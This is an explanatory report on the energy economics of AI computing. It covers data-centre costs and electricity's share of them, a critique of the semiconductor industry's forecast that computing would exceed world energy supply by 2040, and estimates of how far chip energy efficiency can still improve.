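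Bernstein also calculated that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of a site's cost, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. Stronger competition could therefore make computing capacity cheaper without any improvement in technology. The profit still belongs in a comparison with GWP because value added includes profits as well as wages.

These prices allow an updated version of AI Impacts' check. In Epoch AI's sales table, the rated power of the world's AI chips rose by 6.4 GW during 2025, or about 16 GW with overhead. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $660 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent more than $400 billion on capital investment that year.

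The two sums differ in coverage, since the companies' figure includes warehouses and ordinary servers but leaves out Chinese firms and specialist cloud companies. Many of the chips sold in 2025 were also still to be installed in buildings that their owners had not finished paying for. Still, the sums are close enough to make a threefold error in the chip count unlikely, though comparing them could not reveal an error of 50%. Investment on this scale is visible in national accounts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US spending on computing infrastructure at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

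### From purchase price to yearly cost

The parts of a campus have very different lifetimes. The simplest way to calculate a yearly cost is to divide each part's price by its lifetime. The table below uses five years for computing equipment and 20 years for everything else.

This method leaves out the return that lenders and shareholders expect while their money is tied up. Economists include it by multiplying the price by a capital recovery factor:

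capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

where r is the annual return and n is the lifetime in years. At 8% over five years, the factor is 0.25, so a $100 machine costs $25 a year instead of $20. A cost model from Epoch AI uses factors of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the facility, and the last column applies them to Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

| One-gigawatt campus | Purchase price | Yearly cost, price ÷ lifetime | Yearly cost, including return on capital |
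|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $28 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Facility | $11 billion | $0.55 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Electricity, 8.76 TWh at 10 cents per kWh | – | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $41 billion | $7.1 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Electricity's share | – | 12% | 9% |

Electricity is therefore roughly a tenth of the yearly cost, even though the table assumes the site runs at full load all year. Epoch AI uses an average load of 71% and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would cut the bill to about $0.5 billion and the share to between 6% and 8%. Bernstein's price of 15 cents would raise the bill at full load to $1.3 billion and the share to between 13% and 17%. The totals leave out maintenance, staff and taxes, and including them would lower electricity's share a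 little.

Epoch AI estimates that a site whose computing equipment alone can draw one gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year in total. The estimate depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts, rising to about $13 billion if it lasts three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. On Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year in both cases, so its share of the total ranges from under 5% to over 8%. Rapid progress in chips can therefore reduce electricity's share of the cost by shortening the hardware's useful life.

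A single job is charged for the share of the equipment's time it uses. The training run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier takes about 35 million H100-hours with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Assuming servers at $35,000 per chip, a site at $13 per watt and Epoch AI's recovery factors, the run costs about $34 million for servers, $14 million for the site and $7 million for electricity. All three costs would double with 16-bit numbers, or at 20% utilisation and the same power draw.

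### Will electricity stay a small part of the cost?

The share was similar in 2023. Ho and colleagues compared the $30,000 price of an H100 with the electricity it would use over five years. At 700 W and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $3,000, or 10% of the chip's price. The calculation leaves out both the cost of servers, networks and cooling and the power they use. When both are included, a chip in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus uses about $10,400 of electricity in five years and costs about $97,000 to buy and house, so the ratio is still about a tenth.

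Ho and colleagues expected electricity to matter more over time. Hardware has become cheaper much faster than energy has, and a chip that cost almost nothing to make would still need power. An H100 can perform about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule, so a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour powers about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Unless chips become more efficient or electricity gets cheaper, a dollar cannot buy more computation than that, however cheap the hardware.

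That situation is still distant. Electricity would make up half the yearly cost in the table only if equipment and buildings became seven to ten times cheaper per watt, or if electricity cost 70 cents to a dollar per kilowatt-hour. Lower profit margins would raise electricity's share, since Ho and colleagues judged power costs to be comparable to the cost of manufacturing the chips before sellers' markups. But equipment prices per watt have risen recently. A complete H100 server costs about $17 per watt of site power, while the computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $28 per watt. If Nvidia's forecast of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt is right, electricity's share will fall further.

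Electricity is such a small part of the cost that a high price does little to discourage its use. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Doubling the price of electricity reduced that value by $441 million, and opening a year late reduced it by $543 million. They estimate that such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $7 million a month. As long as revenues stay near that level, data centre owners can outbid most other users for scarce power, and delays in building power stations and grid connections will restrain them more than the price of electricity.

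## Why did the chip industry forecast that computing would exceed the world's energy supply by 2040?

In 2015, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chip companies, and the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which manages their joint research, forecast that by 2040 computers would need more energy than the world produced. They repeated the warning in their Decadal Plan of 2020 and 2021, and US government programmes have since quoted versions of it.

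The forecast combined rapid growth in computing with a rule that faster processors need disproportionately more switching. The rule describes single processors well, but it overstates energy use when people add capacity by buying more processors. The 2015 version also overestimated the energy of each switching event by a factor of at least 75.

### The method

SIA and SRC explained their calculation in an appendix to *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015). They extended the growth in Hilbert and López's inventory of the world's computers to 2040, which gave 5 × 10²⁹ instructions per second. General-purpose computers accounted for one ten-thousandth of this, or 5 × 10²⁵.

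They then converted instructions into bit transitions. A bit transition is a single switch between 0 and 1 in a transistor, and a processor makes millions of them for each instruction. SIA and SRC had a conversion rule for general-purpose processors but none for graphics chips and other specialised hardware, so they doubled the result to allow for these at least in part. Finally, they multiplied by the energy of one transition:

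energy = number of bit transitions × energy per transition

For the last factor they used 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which they described as the low end for mainstream systems at the time, counting memory and connections as well as logic. If that value never improved, the total energy used by computing would pass world energy production by 2040.

### The power law

The conversion rule is a power law:

instructions per second = k × (bit transitions per second)ᵖ

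where k is about 0.1 and p is about 0.64, which SIA and SRC often round to two-thirds. If p were 1, ten times as many instructions would need ten times as many transitions. With p at two-thirds, they need 10^1.5, or 32 times as many. With p at 0.64 they need 36 times as many.

The law comes from *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations*, a 2014 chapter by Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni. Zhirnov and Cavin worked at SRC and helped steer the workshop behind the 2015 forecast. The three of them fitted the law to 39 processors that ten companies produced between 1971 and 2011. For each processor, they multiplied the number of transistors by the clock frequency. The result is an upper limit on the chip's transitions per second, because most transistors do not switch in every clock cycle.

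The fit is very close, and two chips from the chapter show what it means:

| | Intel Pentium (1994) | Intel Core i7 2600K (2011) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 680-fold rise |
| Bit transitions per second | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 12,700-fold rise |
| Power | 10 W | 95 W | 9-fold rise |
| Energy per transition | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 1,350-fold fall |

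Transitions grew much faster than instructions, but power rose only ninefold because smaller transistors needed far less energy to switch. If energy per transition had stayed at its 1994 level, the Core i7 would have drawn about 130 kilowatts. The 2015 forecast projected the steep rise in transitions over the next 25 years without the fall in energy per transition that had always accompanied it.

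SIA and SRC acknowledged that nobody clearly understood why the exponent had this value. Written answers after the SIA's webinar *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021) give part of the explanation. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to determine which instructions can run at the same time, and it starts some work before it is clear whether the program will need it. On a GPU, the programmer specifies the parallel work in advance, so the chip can match that performance with less energy. The answers concede that GPUs follow a different trajectory and that the two-thirds exponent describes general-purpose processors.

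### From one processor to the whole world

The law describes what happens when engineers make one processor faster. When a company buys a second, identical processor, instructions and transitions both double. Applying the law to the two processors' combined instructions would instead multiply transitions by 2^1.56, or 2.9. The error grows with the number of processors, and for a thousand identical ones the law overstates transitions by a factor of nearly 50.

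The 2015 appendix converts the world's instruction rate directly into the world's transitions without counting processors, which suggests that SIA and SRC applied the power law to the total. A later figure also suggests this. SIA and SRC's slides for an April 2021 webinar, *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021), give about 10³⁵ bit transitions for 2018. If general-purpose capacity had kept growing at the rate that Hilbert and López measured, it would have been about 10²¹ instructions per second that year. Applying the power law to this capacity as if it belonged to a single processor gives 5 × 10³⁴ transitions, close to the figure on the slide.

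The match is not proof, because the power law gives transitions per second, while the slide pairs its 10³⁵ transitions with a year's energy. Counting chip by chip can also produce the slide's figure. Ten billion processors, each performing 10¹¹ instructions per second, would make between 10³⁵ and 10³⁶ transitions in a year if they were busy about a tenth of the time. The 2018 figure may therefore be reasonable even if the method behind it was not.

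The method matters more for the projection. The Semiconductor Research Corporation and Semiconductor Industry Association's *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, released in October 2020, projects nearly 10⁴⁴ transitions in 2050, a billion times the 2018 figure. At Hilbert and López's growth rate for general-purpose computers, 61% a year, instructions would rise about 4 million-fold between those years. If that growth came from buying more processors of the same kind, transitions would also rise about 4 million-fold. For transitions to rise a billion-fold, either individual processors must become more than ten thousand times faster or the forecasters must have applied the exponent to the total.

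Zhirnov and colleagues had avoided this mistake in their own chapter. To estimate the transitions in IBM's Watson, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, they multiplied the transitions in one processor core by the number of cores, about 3,000. Applying the power law to the combined speed of those cores would have given an answer almost 90 times as high.

### How much energy does a transition take?

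The published values differ by a factor of more than a thousand:

| Publication | Described as | Joules per transition |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 report | current, whole system | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2015 report | target, whole system | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 2020 interim report | current processors, chip only | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 2021 slides | current | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 2021 slides | current general-purpose processors | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 2021 slides | target | 10⁻¹⁸ |

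The 2020 value for current processors equals the 2015 target for whole systems, but chips did not improve a thousandfold in five years. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each value covers and how transitions were counted.

The 2015 value of 10⁻¹⁴ joules per transition was too high, even for a whole system. Watson drew about 200 kilowatts, including its memory and connections, and Zhirnov and colleagues estimated that it made about 10²² transitions per second, which gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per transition. They seem to have counted all the transistors of an eight-core chip for every core, and correcting for this raises the energy to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The 2015 value is still 75 times higher. In their table, 10⁻¹⁴ joules would fit a processor from around 1996.

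The 2021 slides show the problem with the 2015 value for energy per transition. They put the energy used by computing in 2018 at about 10¹⁸ joules, or roughly 300 TWh, which implies 10⁻¹⁷ joules for each of the 10³⁵ transitions. At the 2015 value, the same transitions would have taken 10²¹ joules, or 1,000 EJ, while the world's energy supply was 655 EJ even in 2025. Computing would have exceeded the world's energy supply by 2018, 22 years earlier than forecast.

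The two versions therefore differ in the number of transitions as well as the energy of each one. At 10⁻¹⁴ joules per transition, computing would have to make about 6 × 10³⁴ transitions in 2040 to use the world's energy supply for that year. The 2021 slides give a higher number than that for 2018.

### Why did the date stay at 2040?

SIA and SRC kept the 2040 date even though they changed the numbers. In the interim report, they no longer held energy per transition constant. They estimated that general-purpose computing's energy use was doubling about every three years, while world energy production was growing linearly, by about 2% a year.

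World energy supply was about 600 EJ in 2018. At these rates, if computing used 1 EJ that year, as the slides state, and its use doubled every three years, it would overtake supply in about 2048. If each transition took 10⁻¹⁶ joules, the "current" value on the same slides, computing would have used 10 EJ in 2018 and would overtake supply in about 2037. The published date fits the 10 EJ figure better. Under exponential growth, a tenfold error in the starting point moves the date by only about ten years, so a forecast can start from a very inaccurate figure and still give a plausible date.

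If computing had used 10 EJ in 2018 and grown at the forecast rate, it would have used about 50 EJ in 2025, or half of the world's electricity, which did not happen. If it had started from 1 EJ, it would have used about 1,400 TWh in 2025, not far above Naik's rough guess of 1,000 TWh for all computing a decade earlier.

The higher starting point probably also explains a claim repeated by US government programmes. EES2 (2024), an Energy Department initiative to make chips a thousand times as efficient within 20 years, warned that semiconductors could consume nearly 20% of "planetary energy production" by 2030. A slide from the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) attributes a figure of nearly 25% to SRC. Starting from 10 EJ in 2018, four doublings give 160 EJ in 2030, which is between 20% and 25% of the world's energy. That is more than all the electricity the world used in 2025, so chips could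 not consume that much by 2030. Even if the percentage includes fuel energy lost in power stations, chips would still need roughly half of the world's electricity.

The projection of 10⁴⁴ transitions in 2050 is also incompatible with energy use continuing to double every three years. Together, they would require each transition in 2050 to use less than 2 × 10⁻²² joules, which is below the Landauer limit, the physical minimum for erasing a bit. Even at that limit, 10⁴⁴ transitions would take more than 400 times the world's present energy supply.

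### What did the forecasters mean?

The 2015 statement from SIA and SRC applies only if energy per transition stays at its benchmark value. They did not expect computers to consume all the world's energy, and concluded from the statement that efficiency had to improve radically. In 2020 they added a curve to their chart that shows energy use leveling off. They explained that if growth continued unchecked, "market dynamics" would stop capacity from expanding, so on this reading the danger is that progress in computing stalls.

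The forecast was also part of a request for money. The 2015 report called for a new government research initiative, and the Decadal Plan asked for an additional $3.4 billion of federal funding a year, including $750 million to find more efficient ways of computing. The SIA's *Questions and Answers from SIA/SRC Webinar on the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) states that the plan was meant to significantly increase government spending on semiconductor research. The forecasters therefore had a reason to prefer a dramatic chart and little reason to look for errors that made it more dramatic, though this does not make the arithmetic wrong.

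Engineers noticed the forecast's main weakness within months. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Running Out Of Energy?* (2016), SRC's Celia Merzbacher called the chart a "back-of-the-envelope extrapolation that is meant to make a point". Rowen, a senior engineer at the chip-design company Cadence, accepted that making one processor faster takes disproportionately more power. But he argued that much of the growth in computing would come from using more processors, which increases power roughly in line with computation. With an exponent of 1 instead of 1.56, the crisis would be "decades further out".

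The delay is somewhat shorter on Hilbert and López's growth rate. If capacity grows by 61% a year, transitions grow 2.1-fold a year under the power law and 1.6-fold if they are proportional to instructions. At the slower rate, transitions would take until about 2054 to reach the level that the power law gives for 2040. Energy per transition matters even more. It fell by about 35% a year between the Pentium of 1994 and the Core i7 of 2011. If that decline had continued and transitions had grown in proportion to instructions, total energy would have risen by only about 5% a year. The decline cannot continue indefinitely, but holding energy per transition constant from 2015 was much too pessimistic.

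Rowen also objected that GPUs and other specialised chips often use a tenth or a hundredth of the energy of a general-purpose processor for the same work, so SIA and SRC's simple doubling might understate their benefits. He added that as a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it or find substitutes. Drew Wingard of the chip-design company Sonics pointed out that the chart showed current energy use seven orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, which left engineers plenty of room for improvement.

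Rowen's criticism did not change the presentation much. Zhirnov (2022), in *From Decadal Plan to actionable all-industry Roadmap*, showed the same power law to an EES2 workshop and asked how researchers could raise the exponent from two-thirds to 0.9 or 1. That is a sensible goal for designers of a single processor, but buying more chips already gives an exponent of 1 for the world total.

### Earlier and rival forecasts

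Others outside the chip industry also overestimated computing's energy use. In *Dig More Coal – the PCs Are Coming*, a 1999 Forbes article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and projected that the digital economy would use half of it within a decade. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts, several times what most drew. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the 8% estimate item by item and found it was about eight times too high. In 2010, US data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity.

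*On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, was wrong mainly about growth rates, whereas Huber and Mills got the starting point wrong. Andrae and Edler projected data traffic and multiplied it by the electricity needed per unit, with different assumptions about how quickly efficiency would improve. They projected that communication technology would use 8% of the world's electricity by 2030 in the best case, 21% in the expected case and 51% in the worst. These figures include networks, devices, manufacturing and data centres. Data centres alone would use about 3,000 TWh in the expected case. Andrae published a much lower projection in 2020.

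The range shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the assumed rate of efficiency gain. Over 15 years, a gain of 15% a year divides energy use by about 8, while a gain of 5% a year divides it by only about 2. News reports often quoted the 51% figure without mentioning that it was a worst case.

In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues instead counted servers, storage drives and network equipment, and estimated the electricity each used. They found that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%, while the number of workloads they ran rose about 6.5-fold. A workload is a program or virtual computer running on a server, so the number of FLOP may have grown at a different rate.

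The identity for growth explains how energy use could stay nearly flat. Workloads grew by 26% a year, and the number of workloads per unit of electricity grew by 25% a year, so the two almost cancelled out. Masanet and colleagues identified several causes:

- Servers used about a quarter as much energy per computation, because processors improved and idle machines drew less power.
- Each server ran about five times as many workloads, because software could divide one machine into several virtual ones.
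- Storage drives used about a ninth as much power per terabyte.
- Companies moved work from small server rooms to large cloud data centres, which spend less power on cooling.

A forecast based on traffic or instructions alone would have missed most of this. The chip industry's power law could not have captured it either, because sharing a server among more users changes utilisation but not the processor. SIA and SRC compared their model with outside estimates of energy use, including those of Andrae and Edler and those of Masanet and colleagues. But estimates that differ severalfold can look close together on a chart that spans many factors of ten.

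### Why did the flat period end?

Some of the savings could not be repeated. An operator that cuts PUE from 2.0 to 1.2 reduces the site's electricity use by 40%, but eliminating all the remaining overhead would save only 17% of what is left. A company can move its work out of an inefficient server room only once, and a server that is already busy can take on little more work. Masanet and colleagues expected the remaining efficiency gains to absorb one more doubling of workloads with little increase in energy use. At the growth rate of the 2010s, that doubling would have taken about three years.

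Demand then grew much faster, mostly because of AI. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centres used about 58 TWh in 2014, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. They attributed much of the increase to servers with GPUs, which data centres began installing in large numbers in about 2017. These servers do far more arithmetic per joule than ordinary ones, but each draws several times as much power, and companies bought them for work that hardly existed before.

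Efficiency has kept improving, but too slowly to offset this demand. Epoch AI recorded 2.6-fold growth in the capacity of the world's AI chips during 2025. Even if the chips had become 25% more efficient that year, matching the yearly gain of data centres in the 2010s, their power needs would have doubled.

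## How much more energy-efficient can chips become?

Present chip technology could probably become about 200 times as efficient as an Nvidia H100 before it reaches its physical limits. Ho and colleagues made this estimate in 2023, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. At recent rates of improvement, chips would take 16 to 21 years to reach those limits. But computation is growing so fast that the full 200-fold gain would offset only four to six years of growth.

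The estimate applies to CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all chips today. It builds on a limit that applies to any machine that erases information.

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

A bit of memory is in one of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this must release heat:

1. Before the erasure, the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in, falls by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69.
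2. Total entropy cannot fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
3. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit is therefore

minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (27 °C). Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor of ln 2, but their other uncertainties are far larger than this difference.

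Cooling the computer lowers the limit, though by less than a factor of five even with liquid nitrogen. It would not save energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat back up to room temperature.

To convert the Landauer limit into operations per joule, one must know how many bits each operation erases. An AND gate, for example, loses information when it outputs 0, because three different pairs of inputs produce that output. Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms*, considered two extremes for an Intel server processor, in which a 64-bit computation erases either 64 bits or one bit for each of the chip's 4.3 billion transistors. On their figures for speed and power, the processor used between 40 times and 2.7 billion times the minimum energy. They calculated that progress at the historical rate would close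 the gap in 18 to 59 years, but their inputs give about 8 to 49 years. With estimates this far apart, the Landauer limit is of little use for forecasting unless one also looks at how chips are built.

### Why do real chips use so much more?

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, about 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Part of the reason is that each operation uses many transistors. The chip has 80 billion transistors and performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, which is 148,000 transistors for each operation completed in a cycle. If a tenth of the transistors switch in a given cycle, which is typical, each operation takes about 15,000 switches.

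A multiplier alone needs far fewer transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate about 300 for multiplying two 4-bit numbers and 4,800 for two 16-bit numbers. Some of the H100's transistors serve other number formats, but even if only a third work on 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many as the multiplication requires. The extra transistors control the calculation and move data.

Each switch also uses about 17,000 times the Landauer limit, counting the energy lost in wires. A transistor has to hold its state reliably despite the random motion of electrons, and an energy barrier of only kT ln 2 would let bits flip constantly by accident. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliability raises the energy required by a factor of 10 to 100.

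Wires probably account for more of the energy than transistors. To send a signal, a transistor has to charge the wire leading to the next one. Transistors need less energy as they shrink, but a centimetre of wire takes about as much charge as it did 15 years ago, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. Sending data over long distances takes especially large amounts of energy. A 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), while fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic, so chips have to use each number many times after fetching it.

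Transistors also leak a little current when they are switched off. With the flat transistors of the 2000s, a chip the size of the H100 would lose about 520 W to leakage. The fin-shaped transistors that replaced them reduce this to about 0.01 W, and Ho and colleagues left leakage out of their model.

### The estimate for CMOS

The model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

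energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost in each transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, meaning the charge it holds per volt. L is the length of wire charged at each switch, and V is the supply voltage. The voltage is squared because raising it increases both the charge on the wire and the energy per unit of charge.

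Nobody knows the best values engineers will eventually achieve, so Ho and colleagues chose a range for each. To get an optimistic limit, they modelled 4-bit operations, the least precise that seem useful for AI.

| Quantity | Present chips | Range at the limit | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | – | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit |
| N, switches per operation | about 15,000 (16-bit) | 30 to 3,000 (4-bit) | 300-transistor multiplier with a tenth of it switching, or with tenfold overhead |
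| C, capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Tenfold improvement, or none |
| L, wire length per switch | 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing between transistor gates |
| V, supply voltage | 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Below the best values found in circuit studies, up to the industry's own projection |

The voltage range was a compromise. In theory transistors can work at 0.036 V, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is off, so errors would be frequent. In studies of real circuits, the most efficient voltage was about 0.2 V. Below that, circuits run so slowly that leakage cancels the energy savings. Other researchers think a practical chip needs at least 0.5 V.

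Ho and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range, calculates the energy, and repeats this many times. They made every factor of ten equally likely, so N was as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. They also added correlations of random strength and direction, because the quantities may depend on each other in unknown ways. This widened the spread of results.

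The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of them lie between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶. This spread reflects judgements about plausible ranges, since no one has measured chips at the limit.

The published figures contain a small inconsistency. The paper's range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, matches the formula only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring it gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. This probably changes the central estimate by less than the factor of five.

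Whether engineers can achieve the values in the middle of the ranges matters more. At those values, charging the wire for one switch would take about 130 times less energy than it does now. Lower capacitance contributes a factor of 3, shorter wires a factor of 5 and lower voltage a factor of 8. The 2022 industry roadmap cited in the paper projects much smaller improvements. By 2037, the spacing between gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres and voltage would fall to 0.6 V, which together would reduce the energy per wire by a factor of just 1.7. The central estimate is therefore a judgement about what physics allows, and the industry has no published plan for reaching it.

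### Where does the factor of 207 come from?

To compare the limit with an H100, we have to convert 4-bit operations to 16-bit ones. In long multiplication, every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. A 16-bit multiplication therefore takes 4² = 16 times as much work as a 4-bit one. Dividing 4.7 × 10¹⁵ by 16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

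The square rule works well for some older chips. *Analysis on Energy Consumption in Computing aspect of Microelectronics* (Shankar, 2022) lists the lowest energy per operation among AI accelerators made between 2010 and 2020 as 11 picojoules at 64 bits and 0.8 at 16 bits. That is a 14-fold difference, close to the 16-fold difference the rule predicts. But moving data takes energy in proportion to the number of digits, so the saving can be smaller. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, performs only 8.75 times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 16. If the same ratio held at the limit, chips could become about 380 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits. If energy per operation were instead proportional to the number of digits, they could become about 830 times as efficient.

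All these factors are for the chip alone. Sites with Blackwell chips use about 2.4 times as much power as the chips themselves, so eliminating every other use of power would cut the total by at most another factor of 2.4.

### How long could the improvement last?

Koomey's law is the observation that computers' energy efficiency doubles at regular intervals. Between 1946 and 2000 it doubled about every 1.5 years, according to the studies that Ho and colleagues cite, but since 2000 the doubling time has been about 2.7 years. GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic also doubled in efficiency about every 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023.

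For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a faster rate of 40% a year, which doubles efficiency about every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies growth of only 29% a year. It also notes that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is growth of about 32% a year, which is closer to 29% than to 40%.

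The table gives the number of years needed to get from the H100's efficiency to the limit. The first and last columns of years use the two ends of the factor-of-five uncertainty range.

| Yearly improvement | Doubling time | 41-fold | 207-fold | 1,040-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (before 2000) | 1.5 years | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| 29% | 2.7 years | 14 | 21 | 27 |

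If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach a 207-fold improvement in about 2038. At 29% a year, they would reach it in about 2043. Because the growth is exponential, a fivefold error in the limit would change the date by only five or six years.

This gain is small compared with the growth in computation. If engineers could replace every chip tomorrow with one 207 times as efficient, electricity use would fall to 0.5% of its present level. If computation then grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimated for AI chips since 2022, electricity use would return to its present level in four and a half years. At the more recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would take just under six years.

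Efficiency improves gradually, and electricity use grows in the meantime. If computation grows 2.5-fold and efficiency improves by 40% each year, power demand grows 1.8-fold each year. Starting from the 30 GW of AI chips sold by the end of 2025, demand would equal the world's average electricity use of 3,300 GW after about eight years. Chips would be only 15 times as efficient by then, still far from the CMOS limit. Limited power supply would therefore slow the growth in computation long before chips stopped improving.

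### Have the newest chips come closer to the limit?

Nvidia began shipping Rubin in 2026. The Nvidia specifications give it 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 4 quadrillion at 16 bits. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that the chip can draw up to 2,300 W, or 1,800 W in a more economical setting. Dividing speed by power gives the following peak efficiencies, in trillions of operations per joule:

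| Chip | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| B200 (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Rubin (2026), full power | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Rubin (2026), economical setting | 1,800 W | under 2.2 | under 9.7 | under 19 |

The figures in the last row are upper limits because the chip runs somewhat slower at 1,800 W.

Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin. That figure assumes the chip skips multiplications by zero (sparsity), so using it would overstate the chip's efficiency by more than 40%.

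At 16 bits, Rubin is about as efficient as the B200, and neither is clearly more efficient than Meta's MTIA accelerator, which reached 2.1 trillion operations per joule in 2024. At 4 bits, Rubin is roughly twice as efficient as the B200. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of the arithmetic circuits for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but left the 16-bit circuits unchanged, because the company expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats.

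The 16-bit column therefore understates how much the circuits have improved. Comparing the H100's 8-bit efficiency with Rubin's 4-bit efficiency gives a gain of between five and seven times in four years, or at least 50% a year, but this overstates the improvement because halving the number of bits accounts for a factor of two. At a constant 8 bits, the gain is about 2.7 to 3.4 times, or 28% to 36% a year, in line with the longer trend. Similarly, raw operations per second in Epoch AI's hardware database have grown by around 20% a year, while shorter number formats and circuits built specially for multiplying matrices have increased chip speed further.

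The gains from lowering precision are nearly over. AI number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Rubin has a mode that stores each of a model's parameters as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, but Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that the chip looks up the value and then multiplies at 8 bits. The mode saves memory and data movement but doesn't simplify the multiplication.

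Ho and colleagues calculated their limit for 4-bit operations, so Rubin's 4-bit efficiency can be compared with it directly. The remaining factor of improvement is between about 240 and 310. This is more than the 207 they found for the H100, even though Rubin is a better chip, because under the square rule moving from 16 to 4 bits gives a 16-fold saving, while Rubin achieves less than ninefold. At 16 bits, the remaining factor is between 130 and 170. On either measure, most of the improvement the model allows has yet to be made, and it would have to come from better circuits.

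### The trade-off between speed and energy

A chip can use less energy per operation if it runs more slowly. The energy needed to charge its wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage saves energy, but transistors then switch more slowly. Rubin, for example, has two power settings, and according to Chu and colleagues, the faster one raises a rack's power by 20% and its performance by much less. Several large cloud companies and AI laboratories have chosen to run their chips below full power.

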